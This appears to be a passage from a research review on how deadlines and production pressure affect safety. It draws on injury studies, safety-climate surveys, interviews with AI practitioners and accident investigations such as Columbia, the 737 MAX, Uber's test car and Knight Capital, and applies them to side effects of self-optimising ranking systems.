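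*New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*, published by OHS Insider, reports that about one worker in 24 was injured each year at companies that met or narrowly beat their earnings forecast, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. This matches the difference of roughly 12% that the researchers reported in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Injuries were more common where employees produced more and where companies had cut optional spending, which includes training and supervision. These findings mix time pressure with production pressure, and the spending cuts could harm safety even where nobody felt rushed.

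The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs by more, and among companies with many government contracts. Governments often refuse to buy from companies with poor safety records. In all these cases somebody makes injuries costly or hard to ignore, so the pattern fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which people neglect work that earns them nothing.

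An earnings forecast comes from outside the company, but managers decide how hard to push staff to meet it. Companies that land just above a forecast may differ from others in ways the data do not record. Some companies in the comparison group also pushed their staff and missed anyway, which would make the true effect larger than 12%. Attention from analysts does not seem to be harmful in general. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, a paper accepted by *Management Science*, reports lower injury rates at companies with more analyst coverage, possibly because analysts also ask about safety.

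### Software schedules

In *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time and Effort* (2009), Nan and Harter studied software projects at a large international technology company. They measured pressure by how far customers had negotiated down the original estimates. They expected a U-shaped relationship, in which moderate pressure reduces time and effort but heavy pressure increases both.

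Nan and Harter found this curve for budget pressure, but no significant curve for schedule pressure. They suggested that customers' involvement in the projects had cancelled out the benefits of a tighter schedule. Customers may also bargain harder over some kinds of project than others, so the pressure may not have been random even though it came partly from outside.

Nan and Harter's study cannot show whether rushed teams did worse work, because it adjusted for quality. It in effect compared the time and effort spent on projects of similar quality, which would have hidden any increase in defects caused by a tight schedule. The company studies collected by Kuutila and colleagues are more useful on this point, since several measured quality as an outcome.

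### What the studies counted

The outcomes range from deaths to working hours, and only some of them resemble the side effects of a self-optimising system.

| Study | Source of pressure | Outcome | Who or what bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn; Carpenter and colleagues | Legal deadline for a review | Drug withdrawals and severe warnings | Patients |
| Cohen and colleagues | Year-ends, month-ends and holidays | Reports of harm from drugs | Patients |
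| Liebman and Mahoney | Expiring budget | Mainly an official's rating of a project | The agency and taxpayers |
| Caskey and Ozel | Earnings forecast | Injuries at work | Employees |
| Nan and Harter | Schedule and budget cut in negotiation | Time and effort | The company and its customer |

The drug studies come closest to the case of self-optimising systems. The FDA had a measurable target, finishing reviews on time, and the harm appeared months or years later in people the target did not cover. Workplace injuries also lie outside an earnings target, but they are usually visible at once and are a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. A technology officer's rating mostly concerns whether a project will achieve its own goals, so a recommender system could get the top rating even if it made its users miserable.

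A withdrawal or a warning also requires someone to notice the harm and act on it. If a drug slightly raises the risk of a common illness, doctors may never connect the two. These studies therefore measure only the harms that monitoring eventually detected. A feed that slowly changes people's habits could cause many harms that monitoring would not detect.

### How to study self-optimising systems

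None of these researchers observed a system that changes its own behaviour, and the drugs they studied stayed chemically the same after approval. A comparable study of ranking systems would need deadlines that do not depend on how risky a change is. Some companies stop releasing software before a holiday, and that cut-off would be such a deadline. Researchers would need to group changes by when they entered the queue, not by when they launched, because engineers may hold back the ones that worry them. A change submitted two weeks before the cut-off would then count as rushed even if the team postponed it. Researchers would also have to check that teams were not timing their submissions to get an easier review, a check Cohen and colleagues made for drug companies.

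Somebody other than the team would have to measure the side effects, in the same way for every change. If teams kept their own records, a hurried team that didn't measure users' well-being could look safer than a careful team that measured it and found a problem. The company could avoid this by regularly surveying a random sample of all its users and keeping some of them on the old version for comparison.

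The study would need to be large. If 5% of unhurried changes and 10% of rushed ones had a serious side effect, researchers would need about 435 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies launch that many new systems, but a large platform might make enough changes to its ranking over a few years. Randomly assigning changes to a short or long review would be better still, if the company were willing to delay some of them.

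Harm found six months after a launch might come from something the review missed or something the system learned later. To tell these apart, the company could give one group of users the old system, another a frozen copy of the launch version, and everyone else the version that keeps learning. Comparing the old system with the frozen copy would show what the review missed, and comparing the frozen copy with the learning version would show what learning added. This would work best in the first few months, because a frozen copy becomes outdated as new posts and users arrive.

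## Safety surveys and interviews with AI practitioners

Dates and budgets can show when people were probably in a hurry, but researchers have to ask them what they noticed and whether they felt able to object. Researchers mostly use interviews for AI teams and, in dangerous industries, surveys of safety climate, meaning what staff say about the priority their organisation gives to safety.

According to Griffin and Curcuruto, the psychologist Dov Zohar defined safety climate in 1980 as a unified set of beliefs that workers hold about safety in their organisation. A questionnaire might ask workers how strongly they agree that their supervisor would stop a job to fix a hazard. In *Workplace Safety*, Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009) sorted such questions into eight topics, including management's commitment to safety, training and rewards, and work pressure. Work pressure covers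 workload, time pressure and pressure to take shortcuts, so it mixes time pressure with production pressure. Another topic was how well a team communicates about safety with people outside it. The researchers found no study that measured this, which is a serious gap for a team whose system affects millions of outsiders.

### What the surveys predict

Christian and colleagues combined the results of 90 studies, excluding studies of driving. The table gives their average correlations, adjusted for unreliable measurement. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

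| Survey answer | Outcome | Correlation among individuals | Correlation among groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better safety climate | Accidents and injuries | −0.14 (27,639 people) | −0.39 (421 groups) |
| More work pressure | Accidents and injuries | 0.07 (21,109 people) | 0.33 (103 groups) |
| Better safety climate | Safe behaviour | 0.49 (15,327 people) | 0.51 (598 groups) |
| More work pressure | Safe behaviour | −0.14 (7,065 people) | −0.35 (182 groups) |

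A correlation of −0.39 makes climate a useful but far from reliable predictor of a group's accidents. If climate and accidents both followed bell curves, 63% of the groups in the worse half for climate would also be in the worse half for accidents, compared with 37% of the other groups. For individuals, with a correlation of −0.14, the figures would be 54% and 46%. The link is probably stronger among groups because luck matters less. One worker on a dangerous crew can easily go a year without being hurt, but it is less likely that nobody on the crew will be hurt.

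The figures for work pressure are less certain than those for climate. The group-level correlation between work pressure and accidents comes from only three samples, and its confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.54. At the individual level, one Australian survey supplied 16,446 of the 21,109 people, so the average mostly reflects that survey.

Safety climate had a slightly stronger link with voluntary acts, such as speaking up or proposing a change, than with following mandatory rules. Among individuals, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.48 respectively, though the confidence intervals overlapped. If the difference is real, it matters for side effects, because usually no rule requires an engineer who notices one to report it.

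Most of the evidence on behaviour comes from people rating both their workplace and their own conduct, and someone in a good mood may rate both highly. The accident results seem less vulnerable to this problem. When Christian and colleagues looked only at medical and official records, the correlation among groups was −0.42, stronger than the −0.21 for self-reported accidents.

Other surveys suggest that support from the organisation matters at least as much as pressure. *Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) combined 203 samples covering 186,440 people. In every industry, a supportive environment explained more of the variation in burnout, engagement and safety than any other feature of the job. The most important demand on workers varied by industry. People with more burnout also worked less safely.

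Bronkhorst (2015), in *Behaving safely under pressure*, surveyed more than 6,000 Dutch healthcare workers and found a direct link between work pressure and safety behaviour, which a good safety climate partly offset. Morrow et al. (2009), in *Relationships between psychological safety climate facets and safety behavior*, surveyed 421 North American rail maintenance workers about their managers' attitude to safety, their co-workers' attitude to safety, and the tension they felt between being safe and getting the job done. Of the three, that tension had the strongest link with how safely people said they worked. A deadline may therefore do most harm where staff believe they cannot both meet it and work safely.

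### Accidents also change the answers

*How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) cites several meta-analyses as evidence that safety climate is a robust predictor of safety outcomes. But many of the underlying studies compared workers' current views of safety climate with past injuries. A worker who saw a colleague get injured may rate the company lower because of it.

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies by whether they measured injuries or safety climate first. Among groups, injuries correlated at −0.29 with later climate (251 groups), and climate correlated at −0.24 with later injuries (448 groups). They concluded that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries. The samples are too small to establish such a small difference, but the studies do suggest that injuries and climate affect each other. Among individuals,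 researchers had measured injuries first in 32 samples and climate first in only one study.

Even a survey taken before the injuries does not prove that safety climate caused them. A roofing company might have many injuries every year because roofs are high, and its workers might give low scores for the same reason. Beus and colleagues found a stronger link between past injuries and later climate when questionnaires included more items that did not measure climate. They argue that questions about how dangerous the work is do not measure it. They also found that climate predicted injuries less well over longer periods, so surveys may be less useful for predicting side effects that take a year to appear.

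Injury counts are also biased. Beus and colleagues cite an audit suggesting that American workers fail to report up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing a reward. If one crew has 10 injuries and reports 9, while a more fearful crew has 20 and reports 7, the more dangerous crew looks safer. A company that punishes engineers for delaying launches could get similarly misleading counts of reported side effects.

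### Few injuries and a large explosion

Even an accurate injury count can miss the most serious hazard. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. An independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, reported in 2007 that BP had taken falling injury rates at its American refineries as a sign that it was managing the risk of fires and explosions well. Most refinery injuries are falls, cuts and strains, and handrails and gloves can prevent many of them without making an explosion less likely.

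The Texas City refinery explosion also provides some evidence that surveys can reveal danger. Consultants finished a survey at the refinery about two months before the explosion, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation. Workers expressed an exceptional fear of a catastrophic accident and blamed accidents there on production pressure, time pressure and understaffing. Their answers indicated a danger that the injury rate did not, although the investigators chose to describe the survey after they knew about the explosion.

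A software company's nearest equivalent to an injury rate is probably its count of outages and bugs. A team can steadily reduce that count while its ranking system makes users more anxious. The refinery's workers could hear, smell and see that the plant was in poor condition because they worked beside the tower. Engineers do not experience a feed's side effects this directly, so a survey of their fears would probably be less informative.

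### What AI practitioners say about their work

Research on AI teams seldom includes anything like an injury record. It mostly concerns "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar aims. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 studies used surveys. Only three used contextual inquiry, which involves observing people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments.

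The review describes progress. In the earlier studies, many developers had never tested a model for unfairness, and some discovered bias "by happenstance". Studies since 2023 more often describe regular tests, specialist jobs and written procedures. One researcher, Vaast, interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they felt the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

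Support from employers has improved much less. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. This complaint appears from the earliest studies to the latest, even though companies created many more specialist roles over that period. The count does not show what share of practitioners have this problem, since one interviewee's remark may be enough for a paper to mention it.

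These studies contain evidence about all four stages at which a team can miss a side effect.

### Harms that nobody imagined

Even people whose job is to think about new technology find it difficult to imagine harm. In *"That's Important, but..."* (2023), Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers about the unintended consequences of their work. Most thought these consequences were important but rarely considered them in practice. They had no established method for considering them, and they were rewarded for fast progress and publication. The interviews predate much of today's AI industry and concern research more than products, but commercial developers describe something similar.

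Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied developers who build software on AI models that others have trained. They interviewed 16, surveyed 86 others and classified 874 reports from a public database of AI incidents. Of the 16 interviewees, 14 described testing for failures, but only five described studying a model's risks before building on it. Three described working out what would be sensitive for the software's users. One developer admitted that he had dealt only with the problems he could see, and not with any he had not expected.

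Some practitioners had left ethical questions to their suppliers. One said of people who use Meta's models, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". But a supplier cannot know every use of its model. A model that writes polite answers in a test might cause harm when another company uses it to keep lonely customers talking.

Gao and colleagues also compared what developers worry about with what goes wrong. Irresponsible or unintended use of software received the lowest importance score of eight concerns, yet it appeared in 31% of the incidents. Developers may underrate this concern, but they still scored it 4.2 out of 5, and the public submits the incidents, so they are not a random sample of failures.

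The finding that developers neglect early risk assessment also comes from the 16 interviews alone. The survey covered only the practices that interviewees had mentioned most, and studying a model's risks in advance was not among them. When interviewees brought up indirect harms, such as carbon emissions, the researchers steered them back to immediate technical failures. Many side effects of self-optimising systems are indirect, so the study is probably less informative about them than about crashes, leaks and offensive answers.

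Outsiders could help a team imagine more side effects. Deng and colleagues cite two studies, by Hine and Barnaghi (2024) and by Hopkins and co-authors (2025), in which companies tried to bring in subject experts to evaluate models. The attempts failed because budgets were too small and the experts' timetables did not match the project's. Other companies consult users only after settling a product's main features. By then, users who object to the basic idea can do little more than suggest a different setting.

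### Harms that nobody measured

Practitioners describe time pressure most directly in their accounts of testing. Reviewers often have to fit their work into a schedule that a product team has already set. In studies by Lancaster and co-authors (2024) and Smith and co-authors (2025), practitioners said this left them time for only surface-level bias checks, and that they could have done deeper analysis with more time. Review also lost most of its time in the earlier example of a shortened launch schedule.

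The developers Gao and colleagues interviewed varied widely in how thoroughly they tested. Some asked a model a few randomly chosen questions and read the answers, while others combined automatic measures with human judges. Collecting user feedback about failures was the least common practice in the survey, and about 13% of respondents never did it. Several open-source developers said they released their software as it was and rarely checked what users thought.

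More time would not solve every measurement problem. In the same survey, 74% of developers agreed that a shortage of money and time made failures harder to deal with, but this was one of the less common complaints. More developers complained of too few staff (83%), inadequate benchmarks (85%), and being unable to see how the models worked (87%). Some respondents may tend to agree with any complaint they are shown, so the ranking of the complaints is more informative than the percentages. The ranking suggests that many developers would not know what to measure even if they had more time.

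A lack of knowledge can also make measurement misleading. Kaur and co-authors observed in 2020 that data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. Deng and colleagues report that later studies have found the same habit. More than 120 papers in the review report a shortage of expertise or training, about as many as report a lack of organisational support.

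Side effects are particularly hard to detect in recommender systems. Practitioners told researchers that they need tools for feedback loops and for behaviour that changes over time, but most existing fairness tools examine a model's predictions at one moment. A team could use such a tool correctly and still not learn how its feed will change users' habits over the next year.

### Warnings that went nowhere

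Some people see problems but have no good way to report them. Companies pay outside workers, called annotators, to label the examples a model learns from. Deng and colleagues found that annotators had few ways to object when the labelling instructions seemed biased. Annotators often work to tight deadlines for a separate contractor and have no direct contact with the AI team. Users' complaints go through customer support, which companies rarely design to detect unfairness or slow harm. Turner similarly observed that an organisation can fail to use information because the information fits none of its categories.

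A warning may also have to pass between companies. The developer of a general model often cannot see how its customers' users behave, and the customer cannot see how the developer trained the model. Cobbe et al. (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which nobody can see who is responsible. Giving either company more time would help only if they also shared information.

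Specialists within a company may fail to make themselves understood. Engineers in several studies had no training in explaining a fairness test to managers, and lawyers and policy staff struggled to turn principles into instructions engineers could follow. A warning can therefore reach the right person and still convey very little, and rushed colleagues would presumably have even less patience for working out what it meant.

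### Warnings that nobody acted on

Many practitioners say their managers understood the concern but did not want to pay for it. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, leaders resisted responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Companies assigned engineers to build models first, leaving few for fairness tests. Some responsible AI teams were severely understaffed, and some specialist jobs were insecure. Practitioners took on work outside their roles to fill the gaps, and burned out. Others avoided the field because other work had more resources.

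Metcalf and co-authors reported in 2019 that some organisations had told staff to respond to public scandals, and if possible avoid them, instead of looking for bias. Under that instruction, a side effect matters only if it could become a public scandal. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine AI practitioners, who said they had to justify work on fairness in workplaces focused on deadlines, budgets and performance measures. They had intended to design responsibly, but vague policies and rapid development weakened that intention over time. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is, though the practitioners' account fits the slow drift in Rasmussen's model better than it fits a single decision to ignore a warning.

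Competition may make objections less effective even when a company keeps its ethics team. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using their governance documents, public statements and reports of internal disputes. Frimpong calls it "ethics suppression" when oversight formally exists but has little influence on decisions. Reviewers may lack influence because they can only advise, because faster development leaves them less time, or because responsibility is spread across engineering, legal, policy and product teams.

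These mechanisms are plausible, and the first could operate without any rush. A reviewer who has six months but no power to stop a launch may have less influence than one who has a week and a veto. But public documents cannot show how often reviewers at these companies raised objections and won, because companies seldom disclose that they fixed or dropped a product. All four companies also face intense competition, so comparing them reveals little about its effects.

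There is better evidence that outside demands can shift priorities. Practitioners in several studies said that their employers invested more once customers asked for clearer explanations or a law seemed likely to require them. Some companies judge employees partly on the quality of their documentation, and staff there kept documenting despite the work involved. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this response when an employer starts to reward a task it used to ignore. It also predicts what practitioners fear, that people will produce the document and neglect the thinking it was supposed to record.

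### Who agrees to be interviewed

People with a grievance may be more willing to be interviewed. Imagine 1,000 practitioners, of whom 200 have had a safety review cut short. If 20% of those 200 agree to an interview but only 5% of the rest do, researchers will interview 40 people from each group. Half of the interviewees will report a shortened review, although only a fifth of the practitioners had one. The opposite bias is also possible, because busy people have less time for interviews and employees of secretive companies may be afraid to speak. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people through Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and interviewed 13 of them. They found five more interviewees through their own contacts and discarded two of the 18 interviews as unhelpful.

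Many interviewees work in responsible AI themselves. They know a lot about how reviews go wrong but, like most specialists, have reasons to think their work deserves more time and staff. Product managers, lawyers and executives, who weigh such requests against others, are interviewed much less often. Most participants are in Western countries, and only nine of the 161 papers included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues note that most of the studies concern older AI that classifies or predicts, and that the findings may not apply to systems that generate text and images.

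Interviews are also more likely to reveal ignored warnings than unimagined side effects, because a reviewer can remember being overruled by an executive, but a team can't recall a side effect it never thought of. The literature therefore probably overstates how common ignored warnings are relative to unimagined harms. Comparing developers' answers with an independent list of incidents, as Gao and colleagues did, partly corrects for this.

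Practitioners' explanations of why they missed a problem need more caution than their descriptions of what happened. A reviewer who had three days to test a system knows how long she had, but she can only guess whether she would have found the problem in ten. A shortage of time is also a more comfortable explanation than a shortage of skill. Only two of the 161 studies were controlled experiments, so hardly anyone has checked such guesses by giving some teams more time and comparing the results.

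### Asking staff at the leading laboratories

The companies developing the most capable AI systems are among the least studied. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study how fast, high-stakes work affects responsible AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Frimpong included OpenAI in a comparison but did not interview its staff. Employees who resign in protest sometimes describe conditions inside, but they are few and unusual. Companies can survey their own employees about pressure, as Boeing did before the 737 MAX accidents, but outsiders may not see the results until something has gone wrong.

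A safety climate survey could work at these laboratories if it covered recent events as well as opinions. Staff could report how many days they requested for the last review, how many they got, and what happened the last time somebody proposed a delay. An independent organisation would have to run it, since people who fear their managers are unlikely to be frank with them. It should include the engineers who build the systems as well as the reviewers. If reviewers say they had too little time and the engineers disagree, researchers could check both accounts against the project's records.

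As in the study of ranking changes outlined earlier, the survey would have to come first, and someone outside the team would then have to measure the harm. If the correlation between survey scores and harm were as strong as the −0.24 that Beus and colleagues found for later injuries, researchers would need about 135 teams for an 80% chance of detecting it. One laboratory may not have that many comparable teams, so several rival laboratories would probably have to take part and use the same questions.

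## Accident investigations in spaceflight, aviation, driving and trading

Surveys record what staff think of a risk, usually before its outcome is known. After a serious accident, investigators can also demand e-mails, meeting transcripts and engineering logs. These records let them trace a warning from the person who first noticed a problem to the point where people stopped passing it on. American authorities have published detailed accounts of the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car, and a trading firm's loss of about $460 million in one morning.

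### *Columbia* and the countdown to February 2004

*Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and broken a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry.

NASA had told the White House and Congress that it would launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, a deadline unrelated to *Columbia*'s own mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the date was realistic when planners chose it in 2001. After a series of delays, NASA needed ten flights in under 16 months to meet it. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day. By December 2002 the schedule had no slack left, and managers expected to be one or two months late but kept the target. Senior managers told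 the board there was no undue pressure, but staff described a great deal, and the board judged that the evidence supported the staff.

The shuttle's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, yet debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight. Engineers came to treat the damage as a repair job, much as they had come to accept eroded seals before *Challenger*. In October 2002, a large chunk of foam broke off the tank during the launch of *Atlantis*. It came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where the tank joins the orbiter. Analysts recommended classing the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which NASA had to resolve before the next launch. Managers had done so for every earlier loss they knew of from that spot, but this time they only assigned an "action" to find the cause, and its due date slipped until after *Columbia*'s flight.

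NASA's safety office estimated a 1% chance that the next flight would lose foam from the same area. According to the board, the office had considered only 61 flights, left out three known losses and assumed that the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam, was as likely to do so as the left. The board counted seven losses in 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%. Over ten flights, the chance of at least one more loss would be about 10% at the office's rate and 65% at the board's.

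Analysts spotted the strike on film the day after *Columbia*'s launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Within a week, engineers and contractors had made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could have taken. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several managers, but not the engineers analysing the strike, whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. The managers said no, and NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

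Those engineers took the cancellation as a refusal. They heard that they would have to show a "mandatory need", a phrase most of them could not explain, and without the pictures they could not show how serious the damage was. They relied on a formula called Crater, which Boeing had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, while they estimated the foam at 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the wing's heat-resistant tiles, but they discounted the result because the formula had overestimated the damage in tests with small debris. They did little analysis of the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, where the foam had struck.

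On 24 January, a manager summarised the engineers' work aloud to Ham's team, without their charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but said nothing so far threatened the flight. Ham repeated that conclusion, and the official minutes left out the discussion. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the engineers' group, had already written an e-mail calling the decision not to seek pictures "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

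NASA later calculated that a rescue might have saved the crew if everything had gone right. If managers had confirmed the damage within the first week, ground staff working around the clock could have had *Atlantis* ready by 10 February, five days before *Columbia*'s crew would have run out of ways to clean their air. Ham had said during the flight that there was not much anyone could do about damage, so she saw little value in looking for it.

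Lack of time does not explain why NASA failed to get the pictures. According to one log entry made during the flight, there was "no rush" to review the damage, and managers met only five times in 16 days, although their rules required daily meetings. The schedule probably influenced what they wanted to know, since Ham mostly asked whether the foam would delay the next launch. The board cautiously concluded that the Node 2 date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled both foam strikes, which seems about right.

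### The 737 MAX and its growing trim function

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus had begun selling a more fuel-efficient version of its rival A320. The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS was meant to make the MAX feel the same to pilots as earlier 737s (Fortune, 2020). This helped sales because airlines save money when their pilots do not need new simulator training.

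Boeing first intended MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights revealed a handling problem at low speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also removed a second condition for activation, so one faulty sensor could set MCAS off. MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected the tail's position.

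The hazard assessment did not reflect these changes. *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the aircraft, still used the 0.6-degree limit. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the larger movement, but key certification engineers did not.

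According to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*, Boeing's analysis also assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, but its own test pilots took more than ten in a simulator, including one in 2012 who concluded that the result could be catastrophic. At low speed, MCAS moved the tail by about 0.27 degrees per second. The original limit would have stopped it after roughly two seconds, however slowly the pilot reacted. Under the new limit, the tail would move about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in ten. The redesign therefore made Boeing's doubtful assumption about reaction time matter much more.

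A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a single sensor failed, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The most detailed official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It found that Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX approved MCAS without fully understanding it, and that Boeing removed references to MCAS from pilots' materials. It blamed faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and weak oversight by the FAA. Democratic staff wrote the report, so it has a political perspective, but they drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen formal interviews. Boeing and the FAA said the certification had followed the rules, which the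 committee took as proof that the rules were flawed.

Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) quotes the committee's finding that competition with Airbus led Boeing to make "extensive efforts to cut costs", keep the programme on schedule and avoid slowing the production line. Boeing, like NASA, had a countdown clock. In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives, employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf. Of those who replied, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

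Boeing carried out the survey almost two years before the first crash, so hindsight cannot have influenced the answers. But the survey does not show how many of the respondents worked on MCAS, or whether pressure led anyone to approve something unsafe. Boeing had made the crucial change to MCAS earlier that year. The company also had a reason unrelated to deadlines for keeping MCAS inconspicuous, since a prominent new system might have led the FAA to require simulator training. The evidence for production pressure is therefore stronger than the evidence that engineers lacked the time to repeat the analysis.

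The FAA failed to ground the MAX after the first crash, when the danger was already known. In December 2018, the agency estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash came three months after the estimate.

### Uber's test car and the one-second delay

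At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the official account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

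The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Smart Cities Dive reports that the software kept reclassifying her, so it could not predict her path. The newsletter summary *Blind Spot* adds that each change reset the record of her movement. Uber had not designed the system to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path. By then it could no longer avoid hitting her, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

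The software then delayed emergency braking for one more second. Self-driving cars sometimes detect emergencies that do not exist, and braking hard for a plastic bag can cause a rear-end crash. Uber's engineers had therefore programmed the delay to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to intervene. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the car only slowed gradually and sounded an alarm. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

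The car was travelling at about 40 miles per hour. If the brakes had needed 0.3 seconds to take effect and had then slowed the car by 7 metres per second every second, starting to brake 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the speed of the collision to about 22 miles per hour. Herzberg might still have died, but people are much more likely to survive at that speed. With the one-second delay, the car had only 0.2 seconds left to brake and hit her at nearly its original speed.

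These choices made the operator the main defence against a sudden hazard. But less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). Uber said the second operator had mainly recorded data, but a second person might still have noticed the operator watching a video on her phone. Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan, so it had no established way to consider how the braking delay and the staff cut would combine.

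*The New York Times* reported shortly after the crash that some of the company's employees had objected to the use of a single operator. *The Information* later published an e-mail in which Robbie Miller, an operations manager, warned executives and lawyers that the test cars were often involved in collisions and that operators were not properly vetted or trained. He sent it five days before Herzberg's death, which left little time to reform the testing programme, but the company could have suspended it.

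The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It said Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against their inattention contributed, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did also contributed.

The evidence of haste comes mostly from the press. According to *The New York Times*, Uber hoped to start a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018, and its new chief executive was due to visit the Arizona programme in April. Uber judged progress partly by how many miles its cars travelled between human interventions, and was struggling to reach 13. This score was a flawed proxy for safety, because an inattentive operator would improve it by intervening less. None of this establishes that a deadline caused the braking delay.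 A company under no time pressure might also have programmed a delay, because false alarms are dangerous.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight had to update its software to take part. The exchange's regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approved the programme on 3 July, 29 days before the opening.

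The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into many small ones, and a counter stopped it once the original order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. In 2012 its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and used the same switch to turn it on.

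Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No rule required a second person to check the work, and nobody did. Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 automated e-mails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff did not usually read them.

When trading began at 9:30, the eighth server switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. It made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Senior staff could see a huge position growing, but their monitoring tool did not display the firm's limits, sound an alarm or stop the trading. Staff removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which made the problem worse by switching on Power Peg there too. Knight lost more than $460 million.

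The errors also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. This effect on other investors is closer to a side effect than Knight's own loss is, because the firm could see its loss in its accounts.

The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls, including a limit that would have stopped trading automatically. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The order does not list haste as a cause, and the most important mistakes date from 2003 and 2005, long before the launch. A second technician could probably have found the missing code quickly, so preventing the loss would have taken little extra time. The clearest time pressure came after 9:30, when staff had to diagnose the fault while it was costing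 Knight an average of about $10 million a minute. This fits Perrow's idea of tight coupling well, because the loss grew faster than people could understand its cause.

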